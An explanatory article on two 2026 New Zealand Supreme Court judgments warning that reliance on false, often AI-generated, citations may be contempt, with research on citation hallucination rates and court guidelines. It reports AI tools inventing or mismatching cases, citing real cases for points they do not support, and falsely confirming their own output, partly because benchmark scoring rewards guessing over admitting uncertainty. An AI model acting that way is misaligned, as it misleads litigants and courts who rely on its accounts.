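# The New Zealand Supreme Court's warning on unverified AI citations

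## The two Supreme Court judgments and what they said

In 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand, the country's highest court, warned twice that relying on false citations in court documents may in serious cases be contempt of court. Contempt is conduct that interferes with the administration of justice and that a court can punish. A false citation refers to a case that does not exist, exists under a different reference, or does not say what the person citing it claims. The Court was concerned with generative AI, software that produces new text or other content in response to instructions. Such software sometimes produces false content, including false case law, as if it were fact, an error known as hallucination.

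The Supreme Court first gave the warning on 11 February 2026 in *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* (2026), which arose from a dispute over the care of a child. It repeated the warning on 1 May 2026 in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (NZ) Ltd* (2026), a case about unpaid property loans. Some accounts date the warning to June 2026, but that is when the commentary appeared.

The New Zealand Law Society, the professional body for lawyers, reported *Jones* within days in its *Courts roundup 12 February* (2026). Wider attention came only in late May, after *Chen*. The radio station Newstalk ZB ran *Expert issues warning as more people utilise AI in court* (2026) on 26 May, and the law firm Anthony Harper published *Legal consequences of AI hallucinations* (2026) two days later. On 8 June another firm, MinterEllisonRuddWatts, published *Supreme Court issues warning on AI use* (2026), which called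 *Jones* a recent decision, although it was almost four months old, and did not mention *Chen*. In *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide*, the trade news site LawFuel combined the February judgment with news that the law firm Bell Gully had given the legal AI tool Harvey to all its lawyers. The firm had announced this in July 2025. Readers who saw only this later coverage could easily mistake the story for a single event in early June.

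### Authorities, citations and leave to appeal

An authority is a judgment or statute cited to a court to support a point of law. New Zealand courts decide cases partly by following earlier ones, so a party who can show that a higher court has already settled a point has a strong argument on it. The argument only works if the judge and the other side can use the reference to find the earlier judgment and read it.

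Since 2005 New Zealand's courts have gradually adopted neutral citations, references that a court gives to its own judgments. A neutral citation has a year in square brackets, letters for the court and a number. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which hosts the country's legal style guide, lists the letters: NZSC for the Supreme Court, NZCA for the Court of Appeal and NZHC for the High Court. CAUL's *Citing Cases*, a chapter of a University of Auckland textbook, gives the example of *Macken v Jervis* [2014] NZHC 3408, the High Court's 3,408th case of 2014. *Jones* is [2026] NZSC 1 and *Chen* is [2026] NZSC 40. The numbers only roughly follow date order, since [2026] NZSC 2 is dated 10 February, a day before *Jones*. People also make citation errors without using AI. The Law Society's round-up gave the wrong year for *Jones*, citing it as [2025] NZSC 1.

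Older cases and many important newer ones also have a reference to a printed series of law reports. For example, "[2002] 3 NZLR 827" refers to page 827 of the third volume of the New Zealand Law Reports for 2002.

One of the citations that Mr Jones gave the Supreme Court was "Teddy v Police [2015] NZSC 62". There is a real Teddy case. Elvis Teddy took a boat out to protest against deep-sea oil exploration off the Gisborne coast, and police arrested him outside territorial waters in April 2011, according to RNZ's *Boat protester loses appeal over arrest* (2014). He argued that they had no power to arrest him there, lost in the Court of Appeal, and asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. It refused on 17 February 2015. The judiciary's website lists that judgment as *Elvis Heremia Teddy v New Zealand Poice* [sic], with the reference [2015] NZSC 6. The reference [2015] NZSC 62 belongs to *Siemer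 v Brown*, a judgment of 15 May 2015 between different people.

This is a mismatched citation, which pairs a real case name with a reference that belongs to another case or to none. This one is easy to miss because a search for the name finds a real case and a search for the reference finds a real Supreme Court judgment. Only someone who compares the two will notice the error.

If no court had ever dealt with anyone called Teddy, the citation would instead be to an invented case. Or Mr Jones might have typed [2015] NZSC 6 correctly but cited the case as proof that a litigant may have a helper beside him in court. The name and reference would match, but the citation would still be false because the Teddy case was about police powers at sea. Citing a real case for a point it does not support is called a misattributed proposition, and nobody can catch this error without opening the judgment.

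*Jones* and *Chen* were both applications to the Supreme Court for leave (permission) to appeal. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Appellate courts*, the Court hears appeals only with its own leave, and must first be satisfied that a hearing is in the interests of justice. A case may meet that test if it involves a matter of general or public importance or a substantial miscarriage of justice.

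Under that test, the Court refused leave in both cases for reasons unrelated to AI, and would have refused it even if every citation had been accurate. Its warnings about false citations therefore carry less weight, because they were not part of the reasons for either decision. The Court did not find anyone in contempt, and it did not have to decide when false citations amount to contempt.

### *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei*

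The Court anonymised the parties as "John Jones" and "Sophie Smith", and anyone citing the case should use those names. A note at the head of the judgment also requires any report of the underlying family proceeding to comply with sections 11B, 11C and 11D of the Family Court Act 1980, which restrict publication.

During a long Family Court dispute over the care of a child, Mr Jones applied for a "safety hearing". This is a screening exercise, not set out in any statute, in which the court considers whether a parent can safely see a child without supervision. The court declined his application. He sought judicial review in the High Court, asking it to rule on whether that decision was lawful, and failed. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 16 July 2025, and on 17 October it refused to recall that judgment (withdraw and reconsider it). Both dates are from NZ Lawyer's *Supreme Court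 stresses serious implications of AI misuse in family law case*.

The Courts of New Zealand case page for *John Jones v Family Court at Whangārei and Sophie Smith* lists the High Court decision as not publicly available. The decision is genuine and has a neutral citation, but a member of the public may not be able to find it. Failing to find a cited case is therefore a reason to suspect the citation, but it doesn't prove that the case was invented.

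By the time Mr Jones reached the Supreme Court, his main complaint was about the Court of Appeal hearing. He had wanted a "McKenzie friend" at the bar table, where lawyers sit, to give "silent assistance, including document management and note-taking". A McKenzie friend helps a party who has no lawyer but does not speak for them. The Court of Appeal had allowed the assistant only to take notes from the public gallery.

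The Supreme Court accepted that a refusal of this kind can raise a question of general or public importance, but this one did not. The appeal concerned whether the Family Court should have dealt with the safety hearing before it considered Ms Smith's application for a protection order. The High Court and the Court of Appeal had both said no, and the Supreme Court saw no sign of error in that. Mr Jones's case was too weak on the law for a helper sitting closer to have changed the outcome. The Court gave him the short extension of time he needed for part of his application, then refused leave to appeal.

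After settling all this, the Court turned to AI in paragraph 7, under a separate heading. Mr Jones had cited a number of authorities which "appear to have been hallucinated" by an AI application. The wording is cautious because the judges inferred the cause from how the citations looked. They recorded no admission and no inquiry into which program he had used.

In footnote 12, the Court gave three examples of real case names with incorrect citations: the Teddy citation, "Awatere Huata v Prebble [2002] 3 NZLR 827" and "Baird v R [2013] NZSC 120". It had looked up both the case with each name and the case with each reference, and found that none had any direct relevance to the application. Mr Jones had also misattributed propositions of law to four other genuine cases, all wrongly cited.

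The three cases the Court named in the footnote are all real but were cited under wrong references, so someone who checked only that a case of each name exists would have passed all three. Some of the commentary has blurred the difference between these and invented cases. Anthony Harper explained the hallucinated authorities as cases that "simply did not exist", and LawFuel wrote of case law that an AI application had invented. Mr Jones may have cited invented cases as well, since the Court gave its three only as examples.

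In the rest of paragraph 7, the Court wrote that misuse of AI has "serious implications for the administration of justice" and for public confidence in the justice system, citing a 2025 English judgment. It said that anyone who files submissions, the written arguments a party puts before a court, must ensure that the authorities in them are "genuine and correctly cited". The Court then quoted the judiciary's guidelines of 7 December 2023 on generative AI, in the version for non-lawyers, which make the user responsible for checking a chatbot's output. It ended by warning that reliance on false citations, including unverified AI output, "may in serious cases amount to obstruction of justice or contempt of court". A footnote cites the same English case and provisions of two New Zealand statutes on crimes and contempt.

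The wording is both wider and narrower than the headlines. It is wider because it warns against relying on false citations from any source, including AI. A litigant who copies an invented case from a website or a friend's old submissions is in the same position as one who got it from a chatbot. The duty to cite correctly also falls on all "persons filing submissions", including lawyers and self-represented litigants. The New Zealand Bar Association's *AI, Accuracy and Advocacy*, which passed the warning on to barristers, put the responsibility on the person who files.

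The Court's warning concerns false citations, not the use of AI itself. MinterEllisonRuddWatts went further than the Court when it summarised *Jones* as making clear that "unsupervised use of AI in court submissions" can amount to obstruction of justice or contempt. A person who lets a chatbot draft an argument and checks nothing has taken a foolish risk, but the warning does not apply if every authority is real and correctly described. Even for false citations, the Court said only that they "may" amount to obstruction or contempt "in serious cases", without saying what makes a case serious.

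The Court ordered Mr Jones to pay Ms Smith $500 in costs, which is money one party pays towards another's legal expenses. In a single sentence at the end, the Court said it awarded costs because Ms Smith had filed submissions. The award was not a penalty for the false citations.

### *Chen v Goodmore Investments*

Less than three months later, the same three judges, Ellen France, Kós and Miller, had another self-represented litigant before them, Liyun Chen. She had tried to refinance a portfolio of properties held by her, a family trust and two companies. In January 2021 Goodmore Investments, a construction and development lender, made a 12-month loan secured by mortgages over four properties. The borrowers defaulted, and in June 2023 Goodmore accepted an offer of $2.15 million for one of the properties. Tawa Trade Finance, a similar lender, made two further loans in 2022. Neither was repaid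 on time. Tawa sold two properties at auction but was still owed money.

In the High Court, the borrowers argued that the lenders had acted oppressively under the consumer credit legislation and that Goodmore had failed in its duty to get the best price. They made much the same claims against Tawa. Both lenders won summary judgment, which a court gives without a full trial when a claim or defence has no real substance. The Court of Appeal upheld both results. It held that the loans were not consumer credit contracts, so the stronger protections for consumers did not apply.

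Ms Chen filed four applications for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. She repeated the consumer credit argument and relied on a February 2022 valuation of $5.05 million for the property, which had sold for $2.15 million. She also newly alleged that the estate agency had been dealing with itself and that Tawa had not been registered as a financial service provider. The Court found that the proposed appeals were essentially factual and had no realistic prospects. It found that the valuation was no longer relevant by the time of the sale and that the claims about the agency had no evidential foundation. Tawa's registration made no difference, because non-registration would at most have stopped it from enforcing consumer credit contracts.

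In paragraphs 16 and 17, the Court wrote that many of the authorities she cited "are irrelevant or do not exist" and in either case appeared to be hallucinations of a generative AI application. Unlike the footnote in *Jones*, *Chen* names invented cases, along with a real case cited for something it was not about. The Court quoted *Jones* on the administration of justice and on the duty of those who file submissions, and repeated that such misuse may in serious cases be obstruction of justice or contempt.

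The Court then said, as it had not in *Jones*, that some such cases "may call for costs sanctions". A losing party in a civil case commonly has to pay some costs anyway. A costs sanction is an order that a court makes, or makes larger, because of how someone behaved in the case. It is much more common than contempt, and a litigant who has filed a false citation is more likely to face it. The Court declined to impose one on Ms Chen "in all the circumstances of this case", without saying which circumstances it meant. It may have been influenced by her lack of a lawyer, or by the false authorities having made no difference to the result, but neither guess is safe to rely on as a rule.

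Ms Chen still had to pay $2,500 in ordinary costs to each lender. The Court's refusal to impose a sanction implies that the costs were ordinary, and its other orders from that month support this. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Leave to appeal dismissed* (2026), three other civil applicants who were refused leave that May also had to pay $2,500: Jeremy McGuire, Anthony Dunstan, and Hailing Wang with Linda Wu. The Court has therefore twice found apparent AI hallucinations in a litigant's submissions without imposing a penalty for them. Buddle Findlay, a law firm that counted "at least two warnings" to self-represented litigants in 2026, concluded that unverified AI research carries serious professional and legal risks for lawyers. That is a sensible inference, though neither case concerned a lawyer's conduct.

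Ms Chen asked the Court to recall its judgment on the ground that justice exceptionally required it. She said that she was not a lawyer, that the lawyer she wanted had been overseas when she prepared the application, and that she had used the hallucinated authorities in good faith. The judges called these arguments "beside the point" and dismissed the request on 8 May, a week after the original judgment, in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* (2026), [2026] NZSC 54.

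That sentence concerns only the refusal of leave, though out of context it could be read as a ruling that good faith is no excuse for a false citation. The Court had refused leave because the proposed appeals were hopeless, and Ms Chen's honesty about her sources, even if complete, could not change that. The Court did not need to decide on 8 May whether good faith would protect someone from a costs sanction or a finding of contempt.

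She applied again, for recall of both judgments. The same judges refused, without mentioning AI, in the second recall judgment, *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* (2026), [2026] NZSC 63, dated 26 May. They ordered her to pay Goodmore a further $1,200 because it had filed submissions in response, and directed the Registrar to accept no more recall applications in the case.

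## Why AI tools produce false citations, and how often

The Supreme Court did not find out which program Mr Jones had used, or how it produced "Teddy v Police [2015] NZSC 62". But the way language models generate text makes such errors likely, and researchers have measured how often some models and legal research tools make them.

### How a language model writes a citation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. To answer a question, the model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one of them to the answer and repeats the process. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool. In its *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Courts of New Zealand tells lawyers that chatbots "are not search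 engines".

A citation is easy to imitate because its form is so regular. In a New Zealand criminal appeal, a surname and "v" are usually followed by "R" or "Police", then a neutral citation. The number in the neutral citation cannot be inferred from the parties' names or the legal issue, because it depends on the order in which the court numbered its judgments that year. A model may reproduce [2015] NZSC 6 if the Teddy judgment appeared often enough in its training text. Otherwise, it will probably still produce a number, because text of this form nearly always has one there.

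When the model makes up the name as well, the whole case is invented. Library staff at the New Zealand Law Society looked into cases people had requested and found they were fictitious. The Society's *Beware of legal citations from ChatGPT* gives an example in which ChatGPT, asked about the leading case on economic disparity under the Property (Relationships) Act, replied with convincing cases that do not exist.

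A mismatched citation can arise when the training text gave the model a plausible name but no reliable link to the reference. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page exist, but they belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

AI tools can also cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, because the model writes the sentence around a citation the same way it writes the citation. If a user asks for a case supporting a point, the most likely reply is a sentence saying that some case supports it. One American lawyer's brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about proving exactly what a defamatory statement said. Liu and colleagues report that the judgment contains nothing on the subject.

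Asking the same chatbot whether a case is real is not a reliable check. Courts of New Zealand warns that chatbots may "confirm that information is accurate if asked, even when it is not". Without a search tool, the chatbot answers the question the same way it produced the citation, by predicting text. Liu and colleagues tested how well models detect errors by planting false citations in excerpts from real American appeal briefs. Without outside sources, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors, and nearly two-thirds of the passages it flagged were correct. With access to a legal database and web search, it found 84.4% of the errors.

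Asking a chatbot the same question in several new conversations gives some indication of whether its answer is false. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked a model each of their legal questions ten times and found that recurring answers were less likely to be false. If a chatbot names a different case each time, the user should distrust all of them. But a model can repeat the same mistake, so a consistent answer still needs checking.

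### Why training rewards guessing

A model could in principle reply "I don't know" when it has no reliable reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often give a false answer instead. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. They consider using the model to sort an equal mix of true and false statements, and prove that its rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its sorting error rate, minus some usually small corrections. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject will therefore produce false ones when it writes about it.

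Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. The paper's example is birthdays. Einstein's appears in many documents, but an obscure person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. For facts like these the authors prove, with at least 99% probability, that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. E is the number of possible wrong answers, which for a birthday is 364. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and is normally small after pretraining. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are each only about half a percentage point. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

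The number in a neutral citation is much like a birthday, although the paper does not discuss case law. A landmark judgment's citation will appear many times in a model's training data, while a minor judgment's citation may appear once or not at all.

After pretraining, developers tune the model, partly to reduce false answers, and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

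They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that is 50% sure would average minus four points by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues' mathematical proof about pretraining covers only models that have not yet been tuned. They reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language, and say these errors would arise even if the model did not write one word at a time. They therefore dispute the common explanation, found in the Guidelines, that chatbots go wrong because they work like autocomplete. Their account of tuning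 is plausible, but they did not test whether different scoring would produce fewer false answers.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal questions based on 1,000 real American judgments and asked for the authorities that the judges had cited, without letting the models search. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100, though a genuine authority that the judge had not cited counted as a miss. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still gave a specific case or citation. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to act as legal research experts and list citations directly. When the researchers told the models to say if they were unsure, the models made up fewer answers but did not get more citations right. A user who adds "do not invent cases" to a question can expect a similarly limited benefit.

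### What retrieval and web search change

With retrieval, an AI tool turns the user's question into a database search, then gives the language model the question and the text of the documents that seem most relevant. The model can then copy a case's name and reference from a real document instead of predicting them, so it invents cases less often. Web search works the same way, but the documents come from the open internet.

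Errors can still enter at each step. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found many in legal research tools that used retrieval. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI gave a real opinion by another judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a party called William Luther. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided, and in another answer treated a company's claim about its own policy as the court's view. Lexis+ AI also described a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

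All these cases are real. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. The tools' publishers had defined the problem more narrowly. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations was true in the sense that the links led to real documents.

A case can also be real and correctly summarised but carry too little legal weight to support the point it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should ask whether a source has the authority to support a claim in the relevant place, court and period. For instance, a dissenting judge's opinion does not establish what the law is.

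Search does not eliminate guessing either. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, found that when ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it often said so but still answered from its training. Kalai and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a scoring system that rewards guesses also rewards them after a failed search.

### Error rates in tests

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They wrote 202 questions on American law and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions to suit a conclusion. Some were ordinary research questions, and others concerned recent changes in the law or contained a false assumption. Legally trained researchers marked each answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement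 or cited a source that did not support it.

By that measure, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was as low as it was partly because the tool left more than 60% of the questions without a complete answer. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported.

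People often misreport these figures. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) gives 17–33% as the share of responses with false citations, but the study counted false statements of every kind. LexisNexis told the trade publication Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and it released a new version of its tool soon after the tests. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results for this reason, but also reports *US v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which an American appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer appears to have used the tool after August 2025. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a newer tool from a major legal publisher can still contribute to a faulty brief.

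Later products did well in the Vals AI report of October 2025. American law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers. In July 2025, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered them. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The specialist tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, but the specialist tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%, partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out elements the markers wanted.

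Incomplete answers also lost marks, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the citations were false. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing. Participants could withdraw before publication, and at least one was a customer of Vals AI. Neither the Stanford study nor this one tested Harvey, the tool that Bell Gully bought.

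The most direct figures on false citations come from Liu and colleagues, who gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's default free model. The tasks involved documents like those in which American courts had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against two legal databases. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

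These rates cover only invented cases and mismatched citations. The researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the points made, so the full rate of false citations is at least as high and probably higher. The rise after 2024 may be connected with which cases the models cited. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for the GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Less famous cases can make for a better-tailored argument, but a model is less likely to have learned their references.

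In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight retrieval systems by combining two search methods with four language models, and asked them 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference material contradicted or did not support it. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one such claim.

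The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether one counts claims or answers, even for the best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Its average answer on data protection law made about 18 claims, so although only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, 20.1% of its answers contained at least one that was. When the researchers replaced the keyword search with one that matches meaning, that share of answers rose to 36.2%.

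Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions that contained a false assumption. A self-represented litigant could easily ask "Which case gives me the right to have a McKenzie friend at the bar table?" even though there may be no such case. Magesh and colleagues had found that legal tools did best on questions with false assumptions, but they gave credit to a tool that only reported finding no relevant sources.

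The systems that wrote the answers and citations in the 2026 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may produce false citations more or less often than these figures suggest. The newest model in any of these studies is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Liu and colleagues used only to detect planted errors. It found 62.8% of them, fewer than GPT-5, but raised far fewer false alarms.

None of these studies tested New Zealand law. In the closest one, Curran and colleagues at the University of Melbourne asked three leading models from late 2024 about everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers compared the answers with the actual law, mostly legislation, and found that the error rate depended significantly on the place. The researchers mention Auckland only as somewhere the same question arises. In December 2023, Courts of New Zealand thought that chatbots'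 training text contained no significant body of New Zealand cases. If that is still true, a chatbot without retrieval probably makes more errors on New Zealand cases than on American ones, but the American percentages don't measure the New Zealand rate.

### Counts of court cases

The best-known count of false citations in real cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

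In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the English barrister Matthew Lee (2026) announced the hundredth British entry on his list on 28 October 2026. He had known of only two or three in February 2025 and had expected better technology to make the problem fade. He provisionally classes 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer, including lawyers representing themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

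Neither list can provide an error rate. That would require knowing how many court documents people had prepared with AI and how many of those contained false citations. Nobody has the first number, and the lists capture only part of the second, because a false citation has to be noticed, mentioned in a decision and then found by the person keeping the list. Misattributed propositions are probably under-counted because they are harder to spot. The growth could come from wider use of AI, more careful judges or better reporting, even if the tools were improving.

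The figures for different groups have the same limitation. If people without lawyers file most of the AI-written documents, they could account for 64% of the entries without being more careless than lawyers. Lee warns against using his percentages to compare error rates.

### The risk in a document with 20 citations

Even with a low error rate per citation, a document with many citations can be quite likely to contain a false one. Suppose that 2% of an AI tool's citations are false and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 citations in a document are sound is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance that at least one is false. At the 6.57% rate measured for GPT-5.1, that chance would be about 74%.

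Now suppose someone checks every citation and catches 95% of the errors. The share of citations that are false and undetected falls from 2% to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 is an undetected error falls to about 2%. If the check caught 84.4% of errors, as GPT-5 did with search tools, that chance would be about 6%.

In practice, citation errors are not independent, because the citations in a document often come from the same tool and concern the same point of law. If the tool has little text on that point, or the user's question contains a false assumption, several citations are likely to be wrong together. Mr Jones's submissions, for example, had at least seven faulty citations.

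The results of Das and colleagues show the same clustering. On the civil code, their weakest system made about six claims per answer, and on average 17.9% of an answer's claims were hallucinated. If the errors had been independent, roughly 70% of answers would have contained at least one. Only 45.8% did, because some answers had several. In one of the GPT-5 systems, three of the 168 answers on the civil code contained 21 of the 71 hallucinated claims.

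Clustering means that, for the same average error rate, fewer documents contain false citations, but the affected ones tend to contain several. In the extreme case, a 2% error rate could mean that one document in 50 has 20 false citations and the other 49 have none. Finding one false citation in a document is therefore a reason to suspect the rest. Failures in checking also cluster, because a person who confirms only that each case exists will miss every misattributed proposition in the document.

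## What court rules ask of people who use AI

New Zealand's courts let people prepare documents with AI as long as someone checks the output. On 7 December 2023, the judiciary issued guidelines on generative AI (the Guidelines) that cover the courts and 30 tribunals and similar bodies. The Guidelines have separate versions for lawyers, for non-lawyers, and for judges, tribunal members and their staff.

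### What users may type into a chatbot

All three versions advise users not to enter information that isn't already public, including anything private, confidential, suppressed or legally privileged. Suppressed information is information a court has forbidden people to publish. Privileged information is mostly confidential communication between a client and a lawyer, which the other side cannot demand to see. Courts of New Zealand warns non-lawyers that some chatbots keep what users type and may repeat it to other people, so a user could accidentally breach a suppression order.

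A parent in Mr Jones's position would need to be especially careful, because the Family Court Act limits what anyone may publish about his case. If he pasted the unpublished High Court decision into a public chatbot to ask for grounds of appeal, he would disclose the kind of information that he should keep out of it under the Guidelines.

Taken literally, the advice rules out giving a chatbot the facts of almost any private dispute. Yet the version for non-lawyers also suggests that a chatbot can help a litigant organise the facts more clearly. A litigant can ask about the law in general terms, or leave out names and other identifying details. That may not be enough if the facts themselves are confidential or make it obvious who is involved.

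Courts of New Zealand tells lawyers and judges to turn off a chatbot's history if they can. Its guidance for non-lawyers leaves this out, although a litigant using a free chatbot at home probably needs it most. Courts of New Zealand also tells judges and court staff to use work devices and, if they have one, a paid subscription. It asks lawyers and litigants who reveal suppressed information by mistake to contact the court's registry as soon as possible.

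### Who must check the output

Lawyers and non-lawyers are both responsible for the accuracy of everything they give a court, and must check a chatbot's output before using it there. For lawyers, "an appropriately qualified person" should do the check. Non-lawyers should check legal information with a lawyer "if possible", and the Guidelines direct them to free resources from the Ministry of Justice, Citizens Advice Bureau, Community Law and the Law Society. A litigant who cannot afford a lawyer still has to check, and the Supreme Court quoted this responsibility in *Jones*.

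Neither version explains how to check a citation. Both warn that chatbots make up cases and misstate the law, but they don't tell the user to compare a case's name with its reference, or to read the judgment to check that it supports the point it is cited for. A litigant could look up the Teddy case, find that it exists, and honestly believe he had followed the Guidelines.

Judges have to check their own chatbot output and any submissions that look as if a chatbot wrote them. Courts of New Zealand gives them a list of "red flags", including American spelling, overseas cases, unfamiliar case names, and persuasive writing with obvious errors. These signs are of limited use. "Teddy v Police [2015] NZSC 62" has a New Zealand name and a New Zealand reference, and many careful lawyers cite overseas cases. If a judge is suspicious, the Guidelines suggest asking a self-represented litigant whether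 they used a chatbot and how they checked its output. A judge may also ask a lawyer to confirm that they independently verified the citations.

The judges' version says that using chatbots for legal analysis is "not recommended". The judiciary has since become stricter. In 2025 it began a pilot of secure AI tools for judges, which continues in 2026. The Office of the Chief Justice's *Annual Report* (2026) lists the pilot's principles, including that judges must not use generative AI for reasoning or decision-making.

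### When users must disclose that they used AI

Lawyers and non-lawyers don't have to disclose their use of a chatbot unless a court or tribunal asks. The reasoning is that a person who has followed the Guidelines, and in particular checked the output, has already dealt with the main risks. Judges don't have to disclose their use at all, but their staff should discuss theirs with their supervising judge.

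A court can ask about AI use at any time, so it makes sense to keep a record. *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Australian court rules by the law firm Clayton Utz, advises keeping a note of the tool, the prompts and the outputs. The same note would let someone in New Zealand answer a judge's questions, especially if it also recorded who checked each authority and where.

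Not disclosing AI use can look bad later, even when the Guidelines allow it. Thomson Reuters quotes a New Zealand judgment about a litigant who withdrew a September 2024 memorandum after the other side's lawyer pointed out signs of AI use. The judges remarked that the litigant had not initially disclosed using AI, but that the "apparently non-existent cases" revealed it. They made no further comment except to refer to the Guidelines for non-lawyers, which did not require disclosure.

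### Whether the Guidelines are current and binding

The judiciary had not replaced the Guidelines by August 2026. In July, the Courts of New Zealand website still listed only the three versions from December 2023. The Chief Justice's annual report, published on 6 August, treats them as current and says an advisory group of judges keeps them under review.

On 12 August the judiciary published new rules of courtroom behaviour for lawyers, replacing etiquette guidelines from 2009, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Updated Courtroom Conduct Guidelines published* (2026). The new rules cover AI only briefly. Paragraph 21 of Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Courtroom Conduct for Counsel* (2026) bans sound recording in the courtroom, including for AI note-taking, and paragraph 23 refers lawyers to the 2023 Guidelines.

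More guidance may be coming. In a speech to Wellington lawyers in about May 2026, Chief Justice Helen Winkelmann described work on frameworks and guidance for AI in the courts, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Inside the Annual Breakfast with the Chief Justice*. She spoke mostly about protecting the human task of judging, so the guidance may concern judges more than people who file documents.

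The Guidelines are not legislation and contain no penalties. The lawyers' version describes itself as a reminder of existing professional duties. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that New Zealand has no overarching AI-specific regulation for its justice system and relies on general law, supplemented by guidance. Ignoring the Guidelines is therefore not an offence in itself. But a lawyer who files an unchecked citation may breach a professional duty, and anyone who refuses a judge's direction to disclose AI use is disobeying the court. Self-represented litigants have no professional duties, but *Jones* requires them to cite correctly too.

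Some of the Guidelines' information about chatbots is out of date. Google Bard and Bing Chat are now called Gemini and Copilot. The warning that chatbots "are not search engines" is still useful, but many chatbots can now search the web, and legal tools can retrieve judgments from a database. The lawyers' version says law firms may "in future" have in-house chatbots that protect confidential information, but Bell Gully has already given Harvey to all its lawyers.

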